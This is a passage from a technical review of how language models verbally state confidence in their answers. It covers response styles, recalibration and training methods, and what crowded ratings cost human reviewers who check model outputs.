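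For a model, the vignettes could be events with a known probability. Suppose it gives 85 to an event with a 60% chance, 95 to an event with an 80% chance, and 90 to its own answer. The 90 would then correspond to a probability between 60% and 80%. But if the chance is easy to calculate, the model may report the result, and its rating would not reflect its usual response style.

Michael and colleagues' questions about age at death are harder to calculate, and their results suggest that such anchors could mislead. For the widest margin, the models' stated chances were too low on average, so someone who used this result as an anchor would raise the models' high ratings. But the same models were overconfident in general. The correction would therefore go the wrong way, whether the models misjudged the life tables or use the scale differently for their own answers.

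### Models with a term for the rater

Item response models estimate the trait and the habits of using the scale together. They describe the odds of choosing one step of the scale over the step below it. Costa and Hauck Filho (2019), in *Methods for the Control of Extreme Response Styles in Self-Report Instruments*, review several versions, including one in which each respondent has a personal multiplier for the thresholds between steps. It can be written as

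log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ω × τ(k)

Here θ is the respondent's trait, δ is how hard the item is to agree with, τ(k) is the threshold for step k, and ω is the multiplier. When ω is small, the thresholds lie close together, so a small change in the trait moves the answer from one end of the scale to the other.

Correcting for response style can change the conclusions. Costa and Hauck Filho repeat an illustration with three respondents who had the same score but had given 4, 6 and 18 extreme answers. In the model without a style term, the respondent with 18 extreme answers had the lowest trait estimate, at −1.70, and the respondent with 4 had −1.47. When the term was included, the respondent with 18 had −1.32 and the respondent with 4 had −1.66. All the methods in the review need many items, preferably of mixed content, because style typically accounts for only a small part of what the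 answers have in common.

When several raters judge the same material, researchers can use a many-facet Rasch model, which gives every rater a severity, α:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

θ now belongs to the thing being rated. A rater whose severity is lower by 1 has 2.7 times the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring steps, so a 50% chance becomes 73%. The model assumes that a rater is equally severe on everything.

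Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted such models to the ratings that nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave to social media comments. The language models answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. On a scale set by human raters, all nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

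However, the models' severity was not constant. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, it differed significantly from the model's general level. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly more severe and cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring steps by almost half. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds were also out of order, so a higher step did not reliably require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question, so agreement among raters doesn't show that a scale works.

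In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models rate 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. Their Rasch model accounted for the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the strictness of each criterion, but its predictions still had a root-mean-square error of 0.83 points. The errors also followed different patterns for models and people. Between the larger models and human experts, the estimated qualities of the summaries had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of the errors had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Correcting each model's ratings for severity would therefore not make them interchangeable with an expert's.

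These two studies concern ratings of other people's and other systems' texts. For stated confidence, θ would be how well supported an answer is, and α would be a language model's reluctance to give high ratings. Applying the Rasch model would require several language models to rate the same answers, or one to rate them under several prompts. The Rasch model estimates severities only relative to one another, so it cannot detect a bias that makes every language model too generous by the same amount.

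Researchers seem to have barely tried these remedies on stated confidence. The closest attempt is the small test of reversed questions on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, but it only measured how far the two directions differed. In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to right and wrong answers from 20 language models on 100 medical questions, then compared each language model's stated chance of error with the chance the Rasch model implied. Their analysis has no term for response style in the ratings, so a gap between the two chances could come from either misjudgement or style.

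Their measure of the gap also depends strongly on the ends of the scale. It uses the logarithm of the stated chance, whose magnitude grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.13 and GPT-5 scored 1.06, although both were among the most able models. Gemini's score is hard to reach without many stated chances at or extremely close to 0, so it may largely reflect extreme responding.

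*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) comes closest to using a severity term. Xu and colleagues asked three open models each mathematical question under five prompts, from cautious to very confident, and adjusted the ratings with a separate shift for each prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B on school arithmetic, the method reduced ECE from 0.105 to 0.028 and raised AUROC from 0.846 to 0.862, compared with a plain average of the five ratings. On another set, ECE fell from 0.048 to 0.018, but AUROC also fell, from 0.828 to 0.813. The method also includes prompt weights and a final recalibration, so these results don't isolate the effect of the shifts. Xu and colleagues fitted the shifts to known correct answers, which a survey researcher could not have done.

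### What known correctness adds

Stated confidence can be checked against the facts, whereas a survey researcher can compare a rating only with other ratings. This check works even for a single model, and it reveals a bias that all models share. If model A is right more often than model B, correcting the ratings this way leaves A with the higher ratings, whereas standardizing each model's ratings would remove that difference.

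Correcting ratings against whether the answers were right still doesn't separate style from misjudgement, because it corrects their combined effect. It also works best when it is clear what the rating refers to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from the chance that the model answers the question correctly, averaged over all the answers it might give. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, 60 is the perfect rating of its chances, but any single answer is either right or wrong. Single answers can still be used to fit a mapping for either purpose, because the luck averages out over many questions, but more questions are needed.

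### How recalibration works

Recalibration requires a set of answers whose correctness is known. There are three common ways to fit the mapping.

- **Binning** sorts the ratings into bins and replaces each rating with the accuracy in its bin.
- **Isotonic regression** also uses observed accuracy but doesn't allow it to fall as the rating rises. If answers rated 90 are right more often than answers rated 95, it merges the two groups and gives both their joint accuracy.
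- **Platt scaling** fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of each rating by a, which stretches or compresses the ratings, and adds b, which shifts them all. With a = 1 and b = −1.21, a rating of 95 becomes 85 and a rating of 70 becomes 41. Platt scaling fits a single curve to the whole scale, so it needs fewer examples than the other methods but can fit badly in places. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so one must first replace 100 with something like 99.9. This arbitrary choice can affect the result for a model that rates most of its answers 100.

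Suppose a model rates 400 of its answers 95, and 340 of them are right. Binning replaces the 95 with 85, the percentage that were right. This removes the 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy and lowers the Brier score for these answers from 0.1375 to 0.1275. A user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence would have accepted all 400 before binning, but will now check them.

But the 60 wrong answers still have the same rating as the 340 right ones. A user who checks 100 of the 400 at random will find about 15 errors, the same as before the correction.

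A mapping that uses only the rating cannot separate answers with the same rating. A strictly increasing mapping also keeps all the other answers in order, and Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that AUROC then stays exactly the same. Every cutoff on the new scale accepts the same answers as some cutoff on the old one, so the user has the same choices as before, with better labels. Isotonic regression and binning can change AUROC slightly because they merge ratings, and binning can also reverse the order of two groups if the higher-rated group was less accurate.

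Shen tested this on the stated confidence of 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and fitted each mapping on 200 questions. The two tasks were school science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows five of the 22 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, science | 26% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.52 |
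| Llama3.1-8B, misconceptions | 51% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 79% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-12B, science | 89% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 92% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.66 |

Gemma3-1B improved the most, but its ratings are almost useless for finding errors. After the correction, a user can learn little more from them than that about a quarter of the model's answers are right. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on science, where the ratings were already so accurate that fitting a curve to 200 questions probably added more error than it removed. Isotonic regression had similar ECEs but reduced about 20 distinct ratings to five on average, and to one in the worst cases, so the user has even fewer cutoffs to choose from.

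Shen also tried temperature scaling, a simpler method that fixes b at 0. It can move ratings towards 50 but not past it, so it can't correct the ratings of a model that rates everything above 50 and is usually wrong. For Gemma3-1B on science, the ECE was still 0.262 after temperature scaling.

Zhao and colleagues compared recalibration with their changes to a model's activations. On one set of factual questions, Platt scaling lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, and their best intervention lowered it to 0.018. Correcting the output can therefore correct ratings on average at least as well as changing the model internally. But binning raised ECE on a set of academic questions from 0.176 to 0.232. This is odd because a bin with plenty of examples should closely reproduce its own accuracy. Many of the bins may have been nearly empty, or the researchers may have applied the method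 incorrectly.

### When the mapping meets a new task

A mapping fitted to a model's ratings on one set of questions may not work on another. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science and 8.94 on misconceptions. A temperature of 0.97 leaves a rating of 95 at 95, while 8.94 lowers it to 58, so either correction would be badly wrong on the other task.

Fitting a separate temperature to each of the 14 combinations of model and task that temperature scaling could handle gave an average ECE of 0.072, compared with 0.155 for one temperature per task and 0.157 for a single temperature overall. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but did not report results for one temperature per model, so the gain could come from knowing the particular combination.

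Confidence cutoffs transferred no better from one set of questions to another. Shen chose a cutoff on the science questions that should have kept errors to 20% of accepted answers, then applied it to the misconception questions. All five models exceeded that limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. The cutoff accepted 96% of Llama3.1-8B's answers, and half of those were wrong.

This failure is also evidence about the cause of the overconfidence. If a model judged its answers well and only distorted the scale in a fixed way, one mapping would correct the ratings on every task. In Shen's study, the median rating was between 80 and 100 in every combination, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The ratings therefore hardly followed task difficulty, and the correction had to supply that information each time.

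*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure for token probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of an easier set of mathematical problems correctly and 35% of a harder one. A mapping fitted on the harder set raised ECE on the easier set by about 0.2, depending on the method, because it lowered confidence that had been mostly justified. A mapping fitted on the easier set reduced ECE on the harder set by 0.08 to 0.21.

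Applying a mapping fitted on Qwen3-4B to Llama raised ECE by 0.46 to 0.66 on the easier set. Qwen's probabilities there averaged almost exactly 100%, so Llama's lower values probably fell in a range where the mapping had little or no data. On the harder set, applying a mapping from Qwen to Llama lowered ECE substantially. A borrowed mapping can therefore work, but checking whether it has requires knowing the correct answers to some questions from the new task.

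The evidence on whether a mapping fitted in one format works in another is indirect. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), changing the scale or wording of the confidence question made stated confidence less stable than changing other parts of the prompt did (0.913 against 0.986 on a robustness score). *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's calibration on one set of factual questions stayed much the same across several scales, including 0–20. Neither study tested this directly. The apparent source of the answer may matter more than the scale, since models rate an answer higher when researchers present it as the model's own. It would therefore be risky to apply a mapping fitted on a model's own answers to its ratings of a user's answers.

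A small sample of answers from the new task is often enough to correct most of the miscalibration. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separate program that estimates how likely a model's answers are to be right. On subjects it had not been trained on, its ECE was 0.271, and Platt scaling with about 100 answers of known correctness reduced this to 0.050. However, a small sample limits how precisely one can correct individual ratings. If 40 of 100 answers are rated 95 and 34 of those are right, the corrected rating is 85, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

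## What can be corrected by asking or training differently?

Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same rating, but asking for the rating differently or training the model differently can. If ECE falls and AUROC stays the same, the method has mostly lowered average confidence, which recalibration could also have done. If AUROC rises, the ratings contain more information. A habit may have weakened, or the model may have learned something new about its own errors.

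### Rating an answer alongside its rivals

When a model gives high ratings to several answers that can't all be right, the total indicates how far to discount each one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin turned this idea into a method called DINCO, which works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes several rival answers.
2. It rates its answer and each rival separately, without seeing the others.
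3. A small second model checks which answers imply or contradict each other, and rivals that repeat one another or agree with the original answer get less weight.
4. The method divides the original answer's rating by the weighted total of all the ratings, or leaves it alone if the total is below 100%.
5. It averages the result with sampling agreement.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answer and 60% and 50% to two rival answers. Step 4 divides 90% by the total of 200%, which lowers the answer's confidence to 45%. If the model gave the same answer in three of five runs, sampling agreement is 60%, and averaging it with the 45% gives a final confidence of 52.5%. If the second rival only rewords the first, each rival gets half weight, so the total is 145% and step 4 gives 62% instead of 45%.

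The ratings in step 2 need to be separate, because a model given all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its ratings add up to 100%.

The method was motivated by the finding, described earlier, that Qwen3-8B's totals were higher on average for trivia questions it got wrong. A model that gave every answer a low rating when it lacked the relevant knowledge would have totals near 100% on questions it got right and near zero on the others, while one that was confident in its wrong answers would have similar totals on both. Many of the questions Qwen got right also had totals above 100%, so a high total is only a rough sign of a wrong answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin added sampling agreement because the answer Qwen was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

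The table gives ECE followed by AUROC. The last row applies when users can't see token probabilities and have to ask GPT-4.1 for its confidence as a percentage.

| Model and questions | Yes/no check | After division | Sampling agreement | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, difficult facts | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
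| GPT-4.1, text only | – | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.161 / 0.605 |

With token probabilities, division raised AUROC for both of these models, so it does more than lower average confidence. With text alone, DINCO is better calibrated than sampling agreement but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern (AUROC 0.697 against 0.748). Someone looking for these models' errors through an ordinary chat interface would do better to ask each question ten times and count the matching answers.

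DINCO needs 32% more computation than sampling agreement with ten runs. For Qwen3-8B, sampling agreement with 100 runs used 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and still gave worse results.

How well division removes acquiescence depends on the form of the habit. If the habit triples the odds of "yes", as in the earlier example, division restores the correct 25% for each of four options when the model has no information about which is right, but it gives 92% to an answer that should get 97%. Division can't correct a fixed default. If a model rates everything 95, its corrected confidence depends only on how many distinct rivals it wrote. The check for duplicates also matters a great deal. Without it, division made Qwen3-8B's ratings worse than leaving them uncorrected, with an ECE of 0.358 and an AUROC of 0.778.

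### Estimating without answering

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) separated the rating from the answer using their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in a separate request. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024, on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level.

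The fairest comparison is with a prompt that also asks for a count out of ten but has the model answer the questions at the same time. Leaving out the answers lowered average ECE from 24.7 to 14.5 points for Llama, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (These averages come from the paper's individual results, because its column of averages has Claude and GPT-4o swapped.)

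Answer-free confidence also responded more to difficulty than ordinary ratings did. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so we can use the published figures to bound average confidence. From college biology to expert physics, accuracy fell by 54 to 63 points. Average answer-free confidence must have fallen by at least 22 points for Llama and 29 for the other two models. If the models were overconfident at every rating on expert physics, their average ordinary ratings fell by at most 13 points. So the method doesn't just lower confidence by a fixed amount. Xu and colleagues found that the models still responded less to difficulty than people had in an earlier psychological study.

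The method also lowered confidence where it had been about right. On college biology, where Llama answered 90% of the questions correctly, its ECE rose from 1.4 points with ordinary ratings to 17.1. On a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4o went from overconfident to underconfident. Its accuracy was 36%, and its average confidence was 78% when it answered at the same time as giving the rating and 25% when it didn't. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the 25% case, but ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.

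A user can't tell from a single count for ten questions which answers to check. The count is more useful for deciding whether to give a model a certain kind of task.

Xu and colleagues also had the models take on roles. All three gave higher confidence as an "expert" and lower confidence as a "layman", while their accuracy hardly changed. This looks like a pure shift in how they used the scale, although low confidence does suit the layman role, since a real layman would get fewer expert questions right. The models' answers did not match the role. A prompt that begins "You are an expert physician" may therefore raise a model's confidence without improving its answers.

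Demographic roles also affected the estimates. Llama and Claude gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, while GPT-4o's hardly differed. The results on race are unclear because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among the underconfident ones.

### Choosing between two options

A model can also compare two things instead of rating one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested this format on personality questionnaires rather than confidence ratings. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people with known personality profiles. The models filled in each questionnaire twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a good impression.

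In the usual format, the models rated 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice format, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and marked on a seven-point scale which one fitted better. The statements in each pair were almost equally flattering, so a model couldn't make a better impression just by picking the nicer one.

With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress significantly shifted all five personality traits in all nine models. With pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. Some of this difference may reflect lower precision, because the pairs produced half as many responses. The profiles estimated from pairs also matched the true ones less closely than those from ratings, although most correlations stayed above 0.5.

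Comparing two statements should also cancel acquiescence, the tendency to agree, which survey researchers class as a response style, unlike the wish to make a good impression. If acquiescence raises the ratings of both statements by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. A preference for the left-hand option or for the ends of the comparison scale would remain.

Researchers could test a model's confidence by asking which of two of its answers is more likely to be right. They would have to match the answers on features that can make an answer sound right whether or not it is, such as length or a familiar topic, and ask about each pair in both orders. The model's choices between answers it had rated 95 would show whether the crowding of ratings at that number hides a finer judgement.

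But comparisons don't directly show how confident a model is. A model that is 90% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another makes the same choice as one that is 40% and 30% sure. Okada and colleagues needed a special statistical model to turn choices into trait levels. To measure confidence, some of the comparisons could ask the model to choose between its answer and an event of known probability, such as drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100. The model's confidence would be the percentage of red balls at which it switches from its answer to the urn.

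### A penalty that rewards accurate ratings

Training can target the rating directly, provided that the penalty for a bad rating has the right shape. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, both between 0 and 1. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If the penalty were the plain distance between rating and outcome instead of its square, the best rating for any answer more likely right than wrong would be 100, and training would teach extreme responding.

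In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the Brier penalty to the probabilities that a model assigns to the numbers from 0 to 100 just before it writes its rating. The loss is the average penalty over all 101 numbers, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose an answer is wrong and the model gives "95" a probability of 80% and "30" a probability of 20%. The loss is 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.74. Training lowers the loss by moving probability from 95 towards smaller numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest on average when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p, the probability that the answer is correct. Training took only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors.

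Reinforcement learning can use the same penalty. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. A right answer rated 95 earns almost a full point, while a wrong one loses 0.90 points at a rating of 95 and only 0.04 at a rating of 20. The expected reward is

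p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

A model can be trained with a reward that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average reward is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. Without the point for a right answer, a model could avoid any penalty by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

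A perfectly trained model would have no response style, but rounding increases the penalty very little, so training does little to remove it. If the true probability is 67%, a rating of 70 adds 0.0009 to the expected penalty.

### Does training add information?

Several groups have tested calibration rewards. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both repeated the method to compare it with their own. The table shows the results before and after training, on tasks like the training tasks and on unfamiliar ones.

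| Training method and model | ECE, similar tasks | AUROC, similar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Rewards, Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
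| Rewards, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Rewards, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Rewards, Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Rewards, Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

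Calibration improved in every row, but in most rows it improved less on unfamiliar tasks. The changes in AUROC were much more uneven. Lee and Lee's results for Qwen2.5-7B seem to reflect only a drop in average confidence, while Qwen3-8B's ratings became much better at separating correct answers from errors in mathematics but hardly any better elsewhere. ConfTuner raised AUROC on unfamiliar tasks for all three models.

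ConfTuner's gains also carried over to another format. Li and colleagues trained the models only on percentages and then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Average AUROC over the five question sets rose from 0.57 to 0.65 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.63 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.66 for Ministral, so the models must have learned more than a preference for lower numbers.

Damani and colleagues tested consistency by adding up a model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. After training, the totals were close to 100% on the training task. On unfamiliar tasks they were still above 100%, but closer to it than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Whatever inflates confidence in rival answers was therefore weaker but still present. A stricter test would be to ask the trained models how likely their answers are to be *wrong*, because a model that had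 only learned to write lower numbers would also write lower numbers in reply to that question.

Wang and colleagues explain why crowding persists after training. Before training, fewer than 5% of the ratings from each of three models were below 50. Training adjusts each number in proportion to how often the model already writes it, so a rating that appears once in a thousand responses is barely adjusted, however good it would be. ConfTuner's loss has the same property, since it weights each number by its probability. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with calibration rewards, its ratings stayed concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematical problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

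They also report that AUROC did not rise during this run. That is hard to reconcile with their final results, which show AUROC 10 points higher than before training on mathematics. The two figures may have been measured on different questions.

Their remedy is to break up the crowding before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). With a success rate of 60%, a right response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value. Adding this stage raised the final AUROC on mathematics from 0.82 to 0.86 and lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. On unfamiliar tasks, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71 and ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Of the training methods here, this one is aimed most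 directly at a response style. The first stage was not enough by itself, because on unfamiliar tasks it nearly halved ECE but reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that is algebraically the same as that of Damani and colleagues. Training reduced the share of the model's wrong answers with a confidence above 70% from 89% to 4%. The Brier score, where lower is better, rules out a uniform cut in confidence as the whole explanation. The trained model was right 35.8% of the time, so a constant rating of 35.8% would have scored 0.230. The model scored 0.166, which it could reach only if its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. It is unclear how much of that ability it had before training.

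On some questions, a model has no information about whether its answer is right, so these methods have nothing to bring out. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compares ConfTuner and other methods on medical questions with images. On a set where the models got only about 20% right, every method had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, about what chance would give. According to the paper, a method with a low ECE at only one level of accuracy may just have matched its average confidence to the average accuracy.

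In theory, calibration rewards don't reduce accuracy, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that in practice training for both accuracy and calibration pulls the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Accuracy was lower with calibration rewards than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.9 points in Damani and colleagues' main experiment and by 7.4 points for a Llama model in Lee and Lee's, but it was 1.2 points higher in Wang and colleagues' run.

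### Teaching a model its own success rate

Sampling agreement is informative but requires repeated runs, so it would be useful if a model could learn to state it in a single run. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B and fixed the procedure and the criteria for success in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The paper calls this measure self-consistency, but unlike sampling agreement, it counts right answers and so requires an answer key.

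The plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching Gemma wrong answers. This removed almost all the low targets, and Gemma learned to write high numbers whatever the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment had failed by the rules fixed in advance.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled, reached only 0.501. So the gain came from pairing each question with its own confidence target, not from practice with the format. But this analysis came after the planned one had failed, and it covers one small model and one training run.

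Training did not teach Gemma to give graded confidence ratings. Of about 1,000 ratings, 494 were 5% and 498 were 95%, because 85% of the training questions had one of these two targets. Gemma was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and on 77% of those it rated 95%, so both ratings were about 18 points too extreme. Training had replaced saturation with something close to extreme responding, which is more useful because a user can now check the half of the answers that contains most of the errors.

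Accuracy was again lower, at 49.7%. It had fallen just as much in the planned version, which did not train on questions Gemma usually got wrong, so those examples probably weren't the main cause of the drop. Because the training changed the answers, some of the gain in AUROC may come from answers that are easier to judge.

Cacioli says the result keeps about three quarters of the information in ten samples, where the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999. That benchmark is nearly circular, because it uses the number of right answers to predict whether an answer is right. Ordinary sampling agreement had an AUROC of 0.785 for Qwen3-8B on questions from the same trivia collection.

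On multiple-choice academic questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy appeared to rise from 54% to 77%, but the cause is uncertain because the trained model also wrote its answers in a different format and the control produced only 66 readable answers out of 498.

Gemma had more information about its trivia answers than the training brought out. A simple probe of the untrained model's middle layers reached an AUROC of 0.837 without changing the answers.

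## Can overseers rely on a model's stated confidence?

An overseer is anyone responsible for what a model tells other people, such as a hospital that uses one to draft advice. Overseers can use stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check, and for this the ratings mainly have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can also let the model abstain when it is unsure, but then the model has to act on its confidence as well as state it. If users see the ratings as a warning about doubtful answers, the ratings should also be calibrated, because users will probably read "90%" as nine chances in ten.

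### What crowding costs a reviewer

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 150 of them are wrong. It gives 600 answers the top rating.

| Rating | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top value | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Anything lower | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |

If people review every answer rated below the top, they check 400 answers and find 90 errors. They would find about 60 by checking 400 answers at random, so the ratings help. But the other 60 errors are in the 600 top-rated answers and reach users. Because those answers all have the same rating, no cutoff would let people review more than 400 answers without reviewing all 1,000. They could check some of the top-rated answers at random, but they would find only about 10 errors per 100 reviews, so halving the number of missed errors would take about 300 more reviews. Recalibration would change the top rating to 90%, which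 is more accurate but doesn't show which of those answers are wrong.

Real ratings can be much more tightly clustered than this. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four systems on 237 questions from the Chinese nursing licence exam and classed scores of 8 or more as high confidence. The table shows what a reviewer would have found by checking only the answers with confidence scores below 8.

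| System | Answers to review | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 15 | 10 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 2 | 33 |

A low score from GPT-4o was a good sign of an error, since four of the five answers with low scores were wrong, but those were only four of its 71 errors. A higher cutoff might have worked better, but the counts can't be used to test this because they group all scores of 8 and above.

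The missed share was smaller in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, where 21 models had to tell authentic clinical guidelines from altered ones. They were right 59.4% of the time, and 35.5% of their errors had a stated confidence of 0.90 or more. This average is close to the 40% in the invented example, but the share varied widely between models and was 85.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

Counting only the errors that a model avoids can also mislead a reviewer. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with two intensive care specialists in predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. Depending on the phase of treatment, the model rated the risk as "low" for 3% to 12% of the patients who developed the complication, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. But the model gave a "low" rating in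 only 22% of all its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists, and it also gave that rating less often than they did to patients who stayed well, so much of its apparent advantage came from using the scale more cautiously. Its average confidence rating was almost the same for right predictions (about 74) as for wrong ones (about 73).

### Screening the ratings before using them

An overseer can check whether the ratings contain any information about correctness before relying on them. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) takes this idea from clinical questionnaires. Personality tests such as the MMPI-3 include validity scales, which detect people who answer "true" to everything or deny every problem. Psychologists look at these scales first and don't interpret the rest of the test if a person's answers fail.

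Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions. After each answer, the model decided whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Six indices, mostly named after clinical scales, summarise these decisions. The last column shows their values for the invented example, counting a top rating as "keep" and any lower rating as "withdraw".

| Index | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
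| L | share of wrong answers the model kept | 40% |
| K | share of wrong answers it bet on | – |
| F | share it withdrew of the answers to questions where at least 85% of models kept theirs | – |
| Fp | share of right answers it withdrew | 36% |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers it withdrew | −24 points |
| TRIN | share of its more common decision | 60% |

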